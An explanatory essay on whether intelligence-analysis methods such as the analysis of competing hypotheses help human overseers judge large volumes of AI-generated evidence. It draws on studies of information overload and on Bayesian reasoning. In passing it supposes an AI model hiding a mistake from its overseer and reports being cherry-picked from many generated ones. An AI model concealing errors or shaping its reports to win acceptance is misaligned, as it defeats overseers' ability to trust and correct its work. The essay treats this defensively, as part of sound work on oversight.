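# Can structured analytic techniques help people oversee abundant AI-generated evidence?

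## Structured analytic techniques and the volume of AI-generated evidence

Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's hypotheses, assumptions and use of evidence visible. Intelligence agencies teach them to people who must reach a judgment from a large body of contradictory evidence. People who oversee AI systems now face a similar problem, because models write faster than anyone can read. Suppose an AI system has examined a company's payment records and concluded that no fraud took place, and a compliance officer has one day to decide whether that conclusion is sound. She has four hundred pages of AI-generated material, made up of summaries of the records, explanations of how the system reached its answer, logs of its actions, and twelve reports that check its work. Nine of the reports support the conclusion and three contradict it. She does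 not have time to read everything carefully, and she does not know whether the nine-to-three majority is good evidence that the conclusion is right.

The officer is an overseer, the person who must decide whether to accept, reject or investigate what an AI system produced. Her four hundred pages are AI-generated evidence, meaning material that an AI model produces and a person uses to judge a question or the model itself. One danger is over-reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is wrong. Rejecting a sound conclusion is also a mistake, and investigating every conclusion takes time.

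### The three families

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, describes the techniques as a way to make analysis conscious and transparent, and so expose biases that go unchallenged when analysts work by intuition. The report follows a US government guide in sorting the techniques into three families.

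Diagnostic techniques are meant to make assumptions and arguments more transparent. In a key assumptions check, the analyst lists the assumptions behind a conclusion and questions each one. The compliance officer might discover that all twelve reports depend on the payment records being complete. Contrarian techniques challenge current thinking. The oldest is devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view. *Smart Savvy Insightful Analytic Tradecraft to Enable Homeland Security* traces it to 1587, when the Vatican designated an official to raise arguments against each candidate for sainthood. Analysts use imaginative thinking techniques to look for new perspectives and alternative scenarios. One example is structured brainstorming, a group process for generating ideas, which might turn up a kind of fraud that none of the reports mention.

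The best-known diagnostic technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst uses a matrix to rate how consistent each item of evidence is with each hypothesis. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

All of these procedures still depend on people's judgments, such as whether an assumption is doubtful or an objection is serious. Artner and colleagues warn that the techniques are unlikely to help once they become a box-checking exercise.

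### How the agencies adopted them

The techniques owe most to Richards Heuer, who wrote articles between 1978 and 1986 for internal use in the CIA's analytic branch, the Directorate of Intelligence. He read the psychological research on how people form judgments from incomplete and ambiguous information, chose the experiments that seemed most relevant to intelligence work, and explained them for analysts. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects the articles.

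In the foreword, Douglas MacEachin, a former head of CIA analysis, concluded from Heuer's work that expertise does not protect anyone from common errors of thought, and that the confidence that comes with it can make the effects of those errors worse. He singled out the chapter on the limits of additional information, writing that analysts too often fit new information into the model of a situation they already hold, when they should use it to question the model. He still maintained that there is no such thing as too much information.

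An episode that the CIA veteran Jack Davis recounts in his introduction to Heuer's book helps explain why agencies wanted written procedures. Robert Gates, who ran CIA analysis from 1982 to 1986, personally reviewed almost every in-depth assessment before publication and sent back many drafts for weak support or poor logic. Analysts and their managers became more careful, but they had no guidelines for meeting his standards, and some of those involved thought much of the extra effort was "wheel-spinning".

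For years the techniques were largely optional. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), that changed after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, both of which observers blamed partly on intelligence failures. Researchers at RAND considered analysis central to both cases, but observed that inquiries into September 11 dealt mainly with relations between the CIA and the FBI and with the FBI's own working methods.

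Iraq was more plainly a failure of judgment. The *Case Study* of Iraq, by the presidential commission that later investigated, describes an October 2002 joint estimate in which US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and possessed biological weapons. The Arms Control Association reported that the commission found the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments on Iraqi weapons.

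The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* requires less than later writers often claim. Mandel and colleagues write that it mandated structured analytic techniques, and *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, an evaluation of twelve of them, makes the same claim. Section 1017 actually requires the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence community, to set up a process ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", commonly called "red-team analysis", of their information and conclusions "as appropriate". Section 1019 provides for regular reviews of finished reports. Reviewers should check, among other things, whether the reports describe the reliability of their sources, express uncertainty properly, keep evidence apart from assumptions, and include alternative analyses where appropriate.

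Neither section contains the phrase "structured analytic techniques". This is partly because "alternative analysis" is an older name for the same methods, as *Smart Savvy Insightful Analytic Tradecraft to Enable Homeland Security* notes. Even so, Congress set a goal and let the agencies choose the procedure.

The agencies filled the gap with handbooks. The 2009 US government edition of the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* became the standard reference. It presents the techniques as ways to deal with complex events, incomplete and ambiguous information, and the limits of the human mind. An earlier version was in use by 2008, when the Defense Intelligence Agency published its own *A Tradecraft Primer* as a companion to it. Training also spread. Artner and colleagues cite a senior Defense Intelligence Agency officer who said the agency was teaching four core techniques to all new analysts. They also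 describe a set of 28 structured models and techniques that Marine Corps Intelligence developed with RAND for the battlefield. Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms.

Testing did not keep pace, and Heuer himself noted in 2009 that no part of the US intelligence community had the authority or the resources to test the techniques systematically. He and his co-author Pherson argued that a technique has "face validity" if its designers aimed it at a proven fault in human thinking and it appears to work. That is a reason to try a technique, but it does not show that the technique makes judgments more accurate. The Primer nonetheless describes ACH as highly effective when there is a large amount of data to absorb, as there is for the compliance officer. Mandel and colleagues found that the Primer cites no evidence for this claim. The National Research Council's *Intelligence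 Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) proposed judging every method by a stricter standard, based on its plausibility in light of basic science and its performance in conditions as close as possible to those analysts face.

### Terms for weighing evidence

Probability theory provides a way to state how much an item of evidence is worth. The likelihood ratio is how probable the item is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if a rival is true. An exercise that Mandel and colleagues gave to intelligence analysts makes a convenient example. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. In the Conda tribe 90 per cent of people are under 40, and in the Acanda tribe 10 per cent are. The man is under 40, so the likelihood ratio for Conda over Acanda is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then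 gives the new odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The Conda make up 30 per cent of the population and the Acanda 5 per cent. The odds therefore start at 6 to 1 in favour of Conda, and the man's age raises them to 54 to 1.

Evidence is diagnostic when its likelihood ratio is far from one, in either direction, so that it separates the hypotheses. Whether an item is diagnostic depends on which hypotheses the analyst wants to tell apart. The man's age helps separate Conda from Acanda, but 90 per cent of the Dengo, a third tribe, are under 40, the same share as among the Conda. His age therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly one between Conda and Dengo and does not change those odds. He also speaks Zimban, as do 75 per cent of the Conda, 75 per cent of the Acanda and 25 per cent of the Dengo. This favours Conda over Dengo by three to one but does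 not help separate Conda from Acanda. In a National Research Council example closer to real intelligence work, a government that recalls its diplomats or puts its forces on alert may intend to start a war or may hope to prevent one.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for a favoured hypothesis or to give such evidence too much weight. For example, a compliance officer who expects to find no fraud might study the nine favourable reports and skim the other three.

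Calibration and coherence also describe the quality of a person's probability judgments. A person is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 80 per cent of the conclusions that a well-calibrated overseer accepts with 80 per cent confidence turn out to be right. A person's judgments are coherent if they follow the rules of probability. An overseer who puts the chance of fraud at 60 per cent and the chance of no fraud at 60 per cent is incoherent, because the two must sum to 100 per cent. Coherence alone does not guarantee accuracy, since a person can assign 90 per cent to the wrong conclusion and 10 per cent to the right one every time.

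### How AI output differs from intelligence material

Like an analyst's file, the officer's file contains items that conflict and vary in reliability, often with no outward sign of which to trust. *Continuous Learning in the DI* (2004), a CIA review of analytic practice, reprints a remark by the agency's head of analysis that analysts usually work from "limited and conflicting information", as if they had 200 pieces of a 1,000-piece jigsaw and no picture on the lid.

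AI-generated evidence is conflicting but seldom scarce. A report from a human source abroad takes recruitment, time and risk. Another report from a language model costs almost nothing, so anyone who wants a conclusion accepted can generate fifty and present only the ten that support it. Those ten are selected evidence, meaning items that someone shows because they favour one side, out of a larger set that existed or could have existed. Nine favourable reports out of twelve are much weaker support for a conclusion if someone picked the twelve from two hundred than if they were the only ones produced.

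The reports may also share an origin. If one model wrote all nine from the same payment records, a single misreading can appear nine times. Items that share a source or a cause are dependent evidence, and together they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, between January 2000 and September 2001. German intelligence controlled him, and the CIA never had access to him. His claims, including one about a fleet of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, set off a series of escalating US assessments, but his information later proved unreliable. An overseer who asks one model the same question many times also gets many reports that depend on one source.

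Fluency is another difference. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Pfaff (2026) warns that AI-written assessments sound authoritative, that analysts may give them too much weight, and that models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses. She adds that an analyst under time pressure may accept such text uncritically. Pfaff argues from theories of cognition and does not measure these effects, so experiments would be needed to establish their size. But if a model's text sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong, that confidence has a likelihood ratio of one and gives the reader no reason to believe the text.

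Other differences favour the overseer. A computer can check some AI output directly, by running a model's code against tests or verifying a formal proof line by line. In the fraud case, a short program can recompute every total in the twelve reports, although it cannot establish whether anyone did the work described in an invoice. The officer can also ask the model the same question again, remove a document to see whether the answer changes, or ask it for the strongest case for the opposite conclusion. Analysts could not rerun a human source such as Curveball in this way. These options are weaker when the model itself is under suspicion, for example of having hidden a mistake, because the evidence then comes from the model being examined.

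### What the comparison leaves open

Do structured analytic techniques improve judgment, and would they improve it for someone in the compliance officer's position? "Improve" could refer to either of the techniques' two aims. One is to reduce error, which a trial can measure as accuracy, calibration, coherence or, with AI output, a fall in over-reliance. The other is to let colleagues and readers follow the reasoning. A technique can make reasoning easier to follow without reducing error.

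Pfaff recommends that agencies reinforce the techniques as AI enters analysis, arguing that they keep human thinking at the centre. That would help the compliance officer only if some step in the procedure made her ask where her reports came from. A key assumptions check could prompt that question, because "these nine reports are independent" is an assumption she can write down and doubt. A procedure that treats each report as a separate item could instead give her nine entries where she should have one. Good results among intelligence analysts would therefore not show that the techniques help with AI oversight. Poor results would not rule it out either, because an overseer can rerun her source and have a machine do part of the checking.

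## Experiments on whether more information improves judgment

The compliance officer has one day to read four hundred pages. She could ask for another day, or ask the AI system for ten more reports. Either would make sense only if more information led to a better decision, and Heuer doubted that. He reviewed experiments in which psychologists gave experts varying amounts of information, then compared the accuracy of their judgments with their confidence. He concluded that once experienced analysts have the minimum they need for an informed judgment, further information generally does not make them more accurate but does make them more confident, to the point of overconfidence. He also warned readers not to take these findings at face value.

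### The horse-race handicappers

Heuer's main example is a study of handicappers, people who predict horse races from the horses' past records. Slovic (1973) described it in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a talk to finance researchers. He was interested in information overload, and racing was a convenient place to study it. He expected the results to hold wherever skilled people combine large amounts of numerical information by judgment.

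Eight experienced handicappers looked at a list of 88 variables from a standard past-performance chart, such as the weight a horse would carry, the jockey's record and the number of days since the horse last ran. Each man picked the 5 variables he would most want to have, then the 10, 20 and 40 he would most want. The researchers gave him data from 40 past races, with the identities of the horses and races removed. He predicted the top five finishers of each race in order and stated his confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. He did this four times for each race, using his chosen 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables in turn.

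*Additional information*, Collins's course notes on decision-making, gives the percentages. With five variables, the handicappers picked the winner 17 per cent of the time and expected to be right 19 per cent of the time. Each race had ten horses, so guessing would have found the winner 10 per cent of the time. Accuracy stayed at 17 per cent with ten variables and with forty, but confidence rose to 24 per cent and then to more than 30 per cent. On average, all of the handicappers' advantage over guessing came from the first five variables.

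Slovic called the flat average "somewhat misleading" in the talk, according to an extract in the blog post *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020). Three of the eight men became less accurate as they received more information, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident. Slovic also had the handicappers judge races a second time. When they had more variables, they changed their choice of winner more often and reshuffled more of the top five. This inconsistency adds random error, which may cancel any benefit from the extra variables.

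The study was small, with only eight people and 40 races. A success rate of 17 per cent in 40 races is about seven winners, so luck could explain why one man gained two winners and another lost two. The study could also have missed a real improvement of three or four percentage points in the group's average. Slovic described the study as still under way, and Heuer cites it as an unpublished manuscript.

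The design also made accuracy unlikely to improve much with more information, because each handicapper received the variables he valued most first. His confidence may have risen partly because he had thought about the same race four times. A comparison group that predicted each race four times from the same five variables would separate the effect of information from the effect of repetition.

Another difference is that the handicappers began with their best five items, while nobody has sorted the compliance officer's four hundred pages by usefulness. She may have to read a good deal before she finds the most useful ones.

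### Psychologists, medical students and army analysts

Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965) describes a similar experiment with 32 psychologists of varying experience. They read a case file about one fairly normal person in four parts, each covering a later period of his life. After each part they answered the same 25 questions about his personality, to which Oskamp knew the answers. According to Heuer, confidence rose strongly but accuracy rose negligibly. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that the change in accuracy was not statistically significant and that more than 90 per cent of the participants were overconfident after the fourth part. Oskamp had four times as many experts as Slovic but only one case, so accuracy may have stayed flat just because the later parts of that file revealed little about the 25 answers.

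Heuer also cites research by Elstein and colleagues on medical diagnosis. Medical students who said their strategy was to collect information thoroughly were significantly less accurate than average, and thoroughness in general had little to do with accuracy. Heuer inferred that forming explicit hypotheses makes the search for information more efficient. That is plausible, but poor diagnostic skill may explain both the thoroughness and the errors, since weak students may collect everything because they do not know what to look for.

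An experiment by Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), described in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), came closer to intelligence work. Army tactical intelligence analysts, in teams of two, read a battlefield scenario, judged which of three routes the enemy would probably use to attack, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received 45 items of intelligence in three rounds of 15. In each round, three items supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral. The teams revised their estimates after each round. At the end, they rated how strongly each item supported or contradicted the route they favoured.

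Teams' confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route they had chosen at the start. Bayes' rule shows why this was a mistake. Suppose a team began by giving the three routes probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The neutral items do not change these. If the supporting items are equally strong, they cancel out between the two leading routes, whose odds stay at 5 to 3. The 45 items could then justify raising the favourite to at most 62.5 per cent, and only by ruling out the third route.

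The analysts' ratings help explain the rise. Analysts usually recognised that an item contradicted their view, but they gave such items less weight than supporting ones, often treated them as neutral, and sometimes dismissed them as enemy deception. Cheikes and colleagues found the same unequal weighting in a separate experiment, where participants' beliefs affected how much weight they gave an item but not whether they read it as favourable or unfavourable.

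### Heuer's four types of new information

Heuer attributes the flat accuracy to experts using far fewer variables than they think. In one of the experiments he cites, by Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, stock market analysts predicted the long-term price growth of 50 securities from figures such as dividend yield and the ratio of price to earnings. They then explained how much weight they had given each figure. The researchers could compare these explanations with a statistical model fitted to each analyst's predictions. Heuer counted at least eight studies of this type, and the model always described the expert's decisions better than the expert did. Experts overstated the importance of minor factors and understated how much a few major ones determined their answers. The psychologist R. N. Shepard suggested that this happens because people remember having considered each factor at some point,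 but do not notice that they seldom consider more than one or two at once.

Heuer then separated new information into four types, which the fraud case can illustrate:

- More detail about a variable that the analyst already considers. The officer reads a longer account of invoices that she has already seen in summary.
- An additional variable. She learns how long each supplier has done business with the company. Slovic's handicappers received information of this type.
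- A new value for a variable already in the analysis. Heuer's example is a handicapper who expected a horse to carry 110 pounds and learns that it will carry 106. The officer might learn that a payment listed as $5,000 was really $50,000.
- Information about which variables matter most and how they relate to each other. She learns that earlier frauds at the company used payments just below the amount that needs a manager's signature, and starts looking at payments she had ignored.

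Heuer held that accuracy depends on the analyst's mental model, meaning beliefs about which factors matter and how they relate, and on correct values for the model's key variables. He therefore expected accuracy to improve when analysts received new values for those variables or learned something that corrected the model. He expected more detail and additional variables to have a negligible effect on accuracy, although they make up most of what analysts receive. They also raise analysts' confidence, because so much material seems to support the conclusion.

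This rule is difficult to test. Heuer acknowledged that a single authoritative report of a planned coup can introduce a factor the analyst had never considered and change the whole judgment. He handled this exception by reclassifying the report as one of the two types of information that improve accuracy. But if an item's type depends on whether it turns out to matter, nobody can use the type to predict whether it will. The distinction is more useful before requesting more material, when analysts can ask whether that material could change a key value or their view of what is important.

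More data do help when people already agree on how to interpret them. Heuer called this data-driven analysis. His example is judging whether a military division is ready for combat, for which analysts follow established rules and mostly need complete and correct data. Conceptually driven analysis has no agreed model, so two analysts with the same data may reach different conclusions. A political analyst who must explain a sudden event abroad from one incomplete report depends almost entirely on assumptions about how that country works. The officer's task involves both kinds of analysis. Checking that the invoices add up is data-driven and improves with more invoices, but deciding whether a pattern of payments indicates fraud is largely conceptual.

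Heuer rejected the jigsaw comparison that the CIA's head of analysis later used. He called it the mosaic theory, and objected that it implies a clear picture will appear once analysts collect enough pieces. He argued that many pieces fit several pictures, and that analysts usually form a picture first and then select pieces to match it. He thought analysis should work more like medical diagnosis, in which a doctor observes symptoms, thinks of illnesses that could cause them, and orders tests to tell those illnesses apart. An officer who worked this way would look for the pages most likely to separate fraud from honest business, and could leave many of the others unread.

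Arkes and Kajdasz (2011), in *Intuitive Theories of Behavior*, describe a study in which Kostopoulou and colleagues gave 84 physicians a case consistent with coeliac disease, and 50 of them misdiagnosed it. The researchers reviewed the case with 38 of those physicians and concluded that the doctors had overlooked information inconsistent with the diagnosis they favoured, irritable bowel syndrome.

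### Larger studies of prediction

Sport has remained a popular setting for these experiments because it supplies many predictions with clear outcomes. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reported three studies in which people received increasing amounts of relevant information. *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011) gives the figures for one of them, in which people who knew college football well predicted games between unnamed teams. They started with six measures of each team's performance and received six more at a time until they had 30. Their accuracy rose from 63 to 67 per cent and their confidence from 68 to 79 per cent, so their overconfidence grew from 5 to 12 percentage points.

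The football experts improved a little, so the result supports a weaker claim than Heuer's. Tsai and colleagues concluded that confidence grows more than accuracy because people do not allow for the limits on their ability to use extra information.

Additional information can also make judgment worse. In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), Hall and colleagues asked people to predict basketball games from performance statistics. Participants who also learned the teams' names became less accurate and more confident. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped.

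Names can be useful to someone who knows nothing else. In *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions*, Ayton, Önkal and McReynolds (2011) found that Turkish students who knew very little about English soccer predicted its matches about as well as English students did. The Turkish students chose the team or city that sounded familiar. So the same information may help one person and mislead another, depending on what other evidence they have and whether the information displaces it.

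Medical Xpress' *When deciding how to bet* (2013) describes a study of attention to detail in which Suk and colleagues analyzed 1.9 billion bets placed with Korea's largest sports-betting company between 2008 and 2010. People who bet on which soccer team would win predicted the overall result better than people who bet on the score. Bettors chose their own type of bet, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the pattern also appeared in laboratory studies where the researchers assigned the bets. These laboratory studies suggest that win-or-lose bettors did better because they relied on general information, such as a team's performance over recent years.

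*Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports 19 experiments in which 10,895 participants made 415,960 predictions about professional games. People who predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting the winner. Kelly's tests ruled out fatigue and inattention as the cause. Neither study varied only the amount of information, but both are relevant to structured techniques because a procedure such as ACH requires many small ratings before the main judgment.

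### Why extra items can make judgments worse

One cause is the inconsistency Slovic saw in his handicappers. Arkes and Kajdasz describe an experiment by Yates and colleagues in which undergraduates and graduate students in finance predicted how companies' stocks would perform. The graduate students knew far more and did worse. They recognised many possible predictors and relied on different ones for different companies, while the undergraduates stuck to the few they understood.

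Nisbett and colleagues asked 59 graduate students in social work to rate how likely it was that each of 12 clients was a child abuser. Some profiles contained one or two facts that other people had judged highly diagnostic. The researchers added up to eight irrelevant facts, such as the client's town of birth. The more irrelevant facts a profile contained, the less the diagnostic facts influenced the rating, which the researchers named the dilution effect.

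This should not happen under Bayes' rule. If one fact has a likelihood ratio of 9 and three others have a ratio of 1, the combined ratio is 9 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 9. Arkes and Kajdasz suggest that the students did something closer to averaging, which would give 3 here. In the officer's file, one page with a forged signature could carry much less weight among fifty pages of routine description.

Irrelevant details made the students' judgments less extreme, whereas the handicappers grew more confident as they got more information. The difference may be due to how relevant the extra information seemed. The handicappers had chosen all their variables as useful, whereas a client's birthplace would seem useless to anyone. If so, irrelevant material is more likely to cause overconfidence when it looks relevant, and more likely to make people miss a decisive fact when it is obviously irrelevant.

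### When more information helps

The largest body of evidence on the other side comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. One question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. Participants could update their forecasts as often as they liked, and most spent several hours a week on research.

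Accuracy and confidence rose together. In the first month, the forecasters were right 57.0 per cent of the time and their average confidence was 59.0 per cent. In the last month of the third year, the figures were 76.1 and 76.4 per cent. The mix of questions had changed, so Moore and colleagues also tracked accuracy and confidence on each question as its closing date approached. Both rose again, and the forecasters remained slightly overconfident.

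The forecasters' results probably differed from the handicappers' largely because they received a different kind of information. Slovic's variables all described the past, and the later ones added more of the same kind of data. The forecasters followed events as they happened, so a news report could change the value of a key variable, which is one of the two types of information that Heuer expected to help. Sometimes the passage of time was informative enough by itself. For example, if two governments have not signed a treaty a week before the deadline, they probably will not sign it in time.

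The tournament also gave participants unusual support. They had to assign probabilities to all possible outcomes that added up to 100 per cent. They regularly saw their scores and leaderboard rankings, and some received training. Moore and colleagues did not vary the amount of information experimentally, so they could not separate its effect from those of passing time and regular scoring.

Even among these forecasters, those who said they were completely sure were right only 84 per cent of the time. That is at the upper end of the 70 to 85 per cent that *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports for people who were sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions.

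Scrutiny may also limit overconfidence. Arkes and Kajdasz compare 284 political experts whom Tetlock studied with Canadian intelligence analysts whom Mandel studied. The political experts' confidence was off by about 15 percentage points, while the Canadian analysts were much better calibrated. The Canadians answered questions about issues they had followed for a long time, and colleagues and superiors reviewed their judgments. Arkes and Kajdasz also stress the value of making a definite prediction and later learning the outcome. According to Heuer, intelligence analysts seldom get such systematic feedback.

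Feedback can worsen judgment when even a good rule is sometimes wrong. Arkes and colleagues asked people to judge from three course grades whether each of 40 students had graduated with honours. Answering "honours" for anyone with two or three A grades would be right about 70 per cent of the time. People who were told after each answer whether they were correct did worse than people who weren't, apparently because wrong answers tempted them to abandon a sound rule. Paying people for accuracy also made them do worse. People did best when the researchers told them to follow the obvious strategy and not try to beat it. An overseer who changes her method every time a report misleads her could make the same mistake.

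These findings do not show that people usually read too much. *Role of actively openminded thinking in information acquisition accuracy and calibration* argues that people rarely overthink before they make an estimate. Heuer's claim also applies only once the analyst has the minimum information necessary, and the experiments do not show how much that is for an unfamiliar file.

Heuer added that more information sometimes lowers analysts' confidence, particularly when it contradicts what they already have. Reading the three reports that found signs of fraud is therefore a better use of the officer's hour than reading a tenth favourable one, whose value also depends on whether it is independent of the other nine. But noticing contrary evidence is not enough, since Tolcott's analysts noticed it and then discounted it.

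Arkes and Kajdasz recommend a precaution named after Russell Alexander, a public health professor. Before the US government decided in March 1976 to vaccinate the population against swine flu, he asked his fellow advisers what new data would convince them that it should not. He received no answer. The officer can ask herself the same question before she opens the three reports, and write down what they would have to contain for her to reject the system's conclusion. Writing this down first makes it harder for her to explain away such a finding later.

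## How the analysis of competing hypotheses weighs evidence

Heuer designed ACH to stop analysts from settling on a favourite answer and discounting the evidence against it, as Tolcott's army analysts did. The analyst compares each item of evidence with every hypothesis before judging any hypothesis as a whole.

### The eight steps

Heuer set out the procedure in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book. Suppose the compliance officer applies it to a pattern in the payment records, where one supplier received fourteen payments, each just below the amount that needs a manager's signature.

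In step 1 she lists the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently. The supplier and the payments may be honest business. An employee may have invented the supplier to steal money, which would be fraud. Or staff may have split real orders into smaller ones to avoid asking for a signature, which breaks company rules but is not theft. Heuer thought more than seven hypotheses were hard to manage. He also warned against dropping a hypothesis merely because nothing supports it yet, and gave the example of deception, which leaves little evidence when it is well planned.

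In step 2 she lists the evidence, including her own assumptions and anything missing. For each hypothesis she asks what she would expect to see if it were true. A real supplier should have left delivery records, so she looks for them.

In step 3, the analyst makes a matrix with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows. She works one row at a time, rating how consistent that item is with each hypothesis. Heuer let analysts choose their own notation, such as pluses and minuses. The version that Mandel and colleagues describe uses a five-point scale: −2 (highly inconsistent), −1 (inconsistent), 0 (neutral or not applicable), 1 (consistent) and 2 (highly consistent).

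| Evidence | Honest business | Fraud | Split orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every invoice adds up | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fourteen payments fall just below the limit | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Warehouse logs show deliveries | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| The supplier has no website or listed phone number | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Sum of negative scores** | **−3** | **−2** | **−1** |

In step 4 she refines the matrix. She rewords or adds hypotheses if necessary and deletes evidence that does not help distinguish between them. She deletes the row about invoices, because an employee who invents a supplier can also make its invoices add up correctly. She keeps a separate list of deleted items.

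In step 5 she adds up only the negative scores in each column. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero, here split orders, is provisionally the most likely.

Step 6 tests how much the result depends on a few items. If an employee forged the warehouse logs, fraud loses its only negative score, rises to 0 and overtakes split orders. The officer now knows to check the logs, perhaps by looking for the goods.

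In step 7 she reports how likely each hypothesis is, including the ones she rejected, and explains why she rejected them. In step 8 she applies Alexander's precaution to future events by writing down which ones would change her mind.

Later versions adjust the negative scores for the quality of the evidence. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes a version in which a highly credible item counts 0.4 more against a hypothesis if it is inconsistent with it and 0.8 more if it is highly inconsistent. An item of low credibility counts 0.3 and 0.6 less, respectively. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reproduces the scoring of a widely used ACH program, in which a highly inconsistent item scores −4 if its credibility and relevance are both high and −1 if both are low. In both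 versions, consistent ratings still add nothing.

### Why supporting evidence does not count

Mandel and colleagues use a short example to show the effect of adding only negative scores. Five items of evidence have ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for hypothesis A, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for hypothesis B. Four items strongly support A, and only one weakly supports B. But B ranks higher because its inconsistency score is −1 and A's is −2.

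Likelihood ratios can show how odd this result is. Suppose each of the four items that support A is twice as probable under A as under B, and the fifth is three times as probable under B as under A. The combined likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 ÷ 3, or about 5.3 in favour of A. If A and B were equally likely at the start, B would be more probable than A only if the fifth item were more than sixteen times as probable under B. The ratings of −2 and −1 do not suggest a difference that large.

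Heuer's reason for the rule was that analysts can compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, and much of that list will fit the rival hypotheses too. Evidence that clearly conflicts with a reasonable hypothesis is harder to find and more informative. He is right that shared support doesn't help analysts choose between hypotheses, but Bayes' rule already gives it no weight, and step 4 of ACH also deletes rows that fit every hypothesis.

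By step 5, therefore, most of the remaining support is in rows that separate the hypotheses. When an item fits one hypothesis and conflicts with the others, the negative scores record the difference. But an item that strongly supports one hypothesis and is neutral towards the rest has no effect on the result, because support and neutrality both count as zero.

### The four-tribe problem

The experiment by Mandel and colleagues about the detained man and the four fictional tribes allows a fuller comparison, because it includes every number needed for Bayes' rule. The Acanda make up 5 per cent of the population, the Bango 20 per cent, the Conda 30 per cent and the Dengo 45 per cent. These shares are the base rates, the probabilities that a randomly chosen person belongs to each tribe. The analysts then received twelve cues about the man, such as his age, his languages and whether he had a job.

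The first cue is that he is under 40. Multiplying each tribe's base rate by the share of its members who are under 40 gives four products that add up to 0.70. Dividing each product by 0.70 gives the updated probabilities, which add up to one.

| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Share under 40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Base rate × share | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.270 | 0.405 |
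| Probability after the first cue | 0.007 | 0.029 | 0.386 | 0.579 |
| **Probability after all twelve cues** | **0.08** | **0.15** | **0.46** | **0.31** |

The other eleven cues work the same way, each updating the previous result. When the man lacks a feature, the calculation uses the share of each tribe that lacks it. Multiplying like this assumes that the cues are independent within each tribe, so dependent evidence needs different treatment.

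Dengo leads after the first cue, but Conda leads at the end. Ten of the twelve cues, including age, cancel out between these two tribes. For example, speaking Zebin favours Conda by two to one, and using social media favours Dengo by two to one. The other two both favour Conda. The man wears traditional clothing, as do 60 per cent of the Conda and 40 per cent of the Dengo, and he does not have fair skin, which is true of the same percentages. Each of these two cues has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so together they multiply the odds of Conda against Dengo by 2.25, from 2:3 to 3:2.

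An ACH matrix can easily fail to show this. Suppose an analyst rates a cue −2 when 10 per cent of a tribe would match the man, −1 at 25 per cent, 0 between 40 and 60 per cent, 1 at 75 per cent and 2 at 90 per cent. The negative scores then add up to −7 for each of the four tribes, so they tie, although Conda is more than five times as probable as Acanda.

Other cut-offs would give different results. If the analyst also counts 40 per cent as inconsistent, Dengo falls to −9 and the other three still tie. The two cues that decide between Conda and Dengo are too weak to affect the scores on the original scale, which treats both 60 and 40 per cent as neutral. Mandel and colleagues make the related criticism that ACH reduces all evidence to three levels of strength because it adds up only −2, −1 and 0.

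### What "consistent" means

Analysts using ACH rate whether evidence is consistent with a hypothesis, but the method doesn't define "consistent". Mandel and colleagues note that an analyst could take it to mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, or just a feeling that the two resemble each other. These readings can lead to different ratings. If the detained man is Conda, the probability that he is under 40 is 90 per cent, but if the analyst knows only that he is under 40, the probability that he is Conda is 39 per cent. One analyst could fairly rate his age as highly consistent with Conda, and another could rate it neutral.

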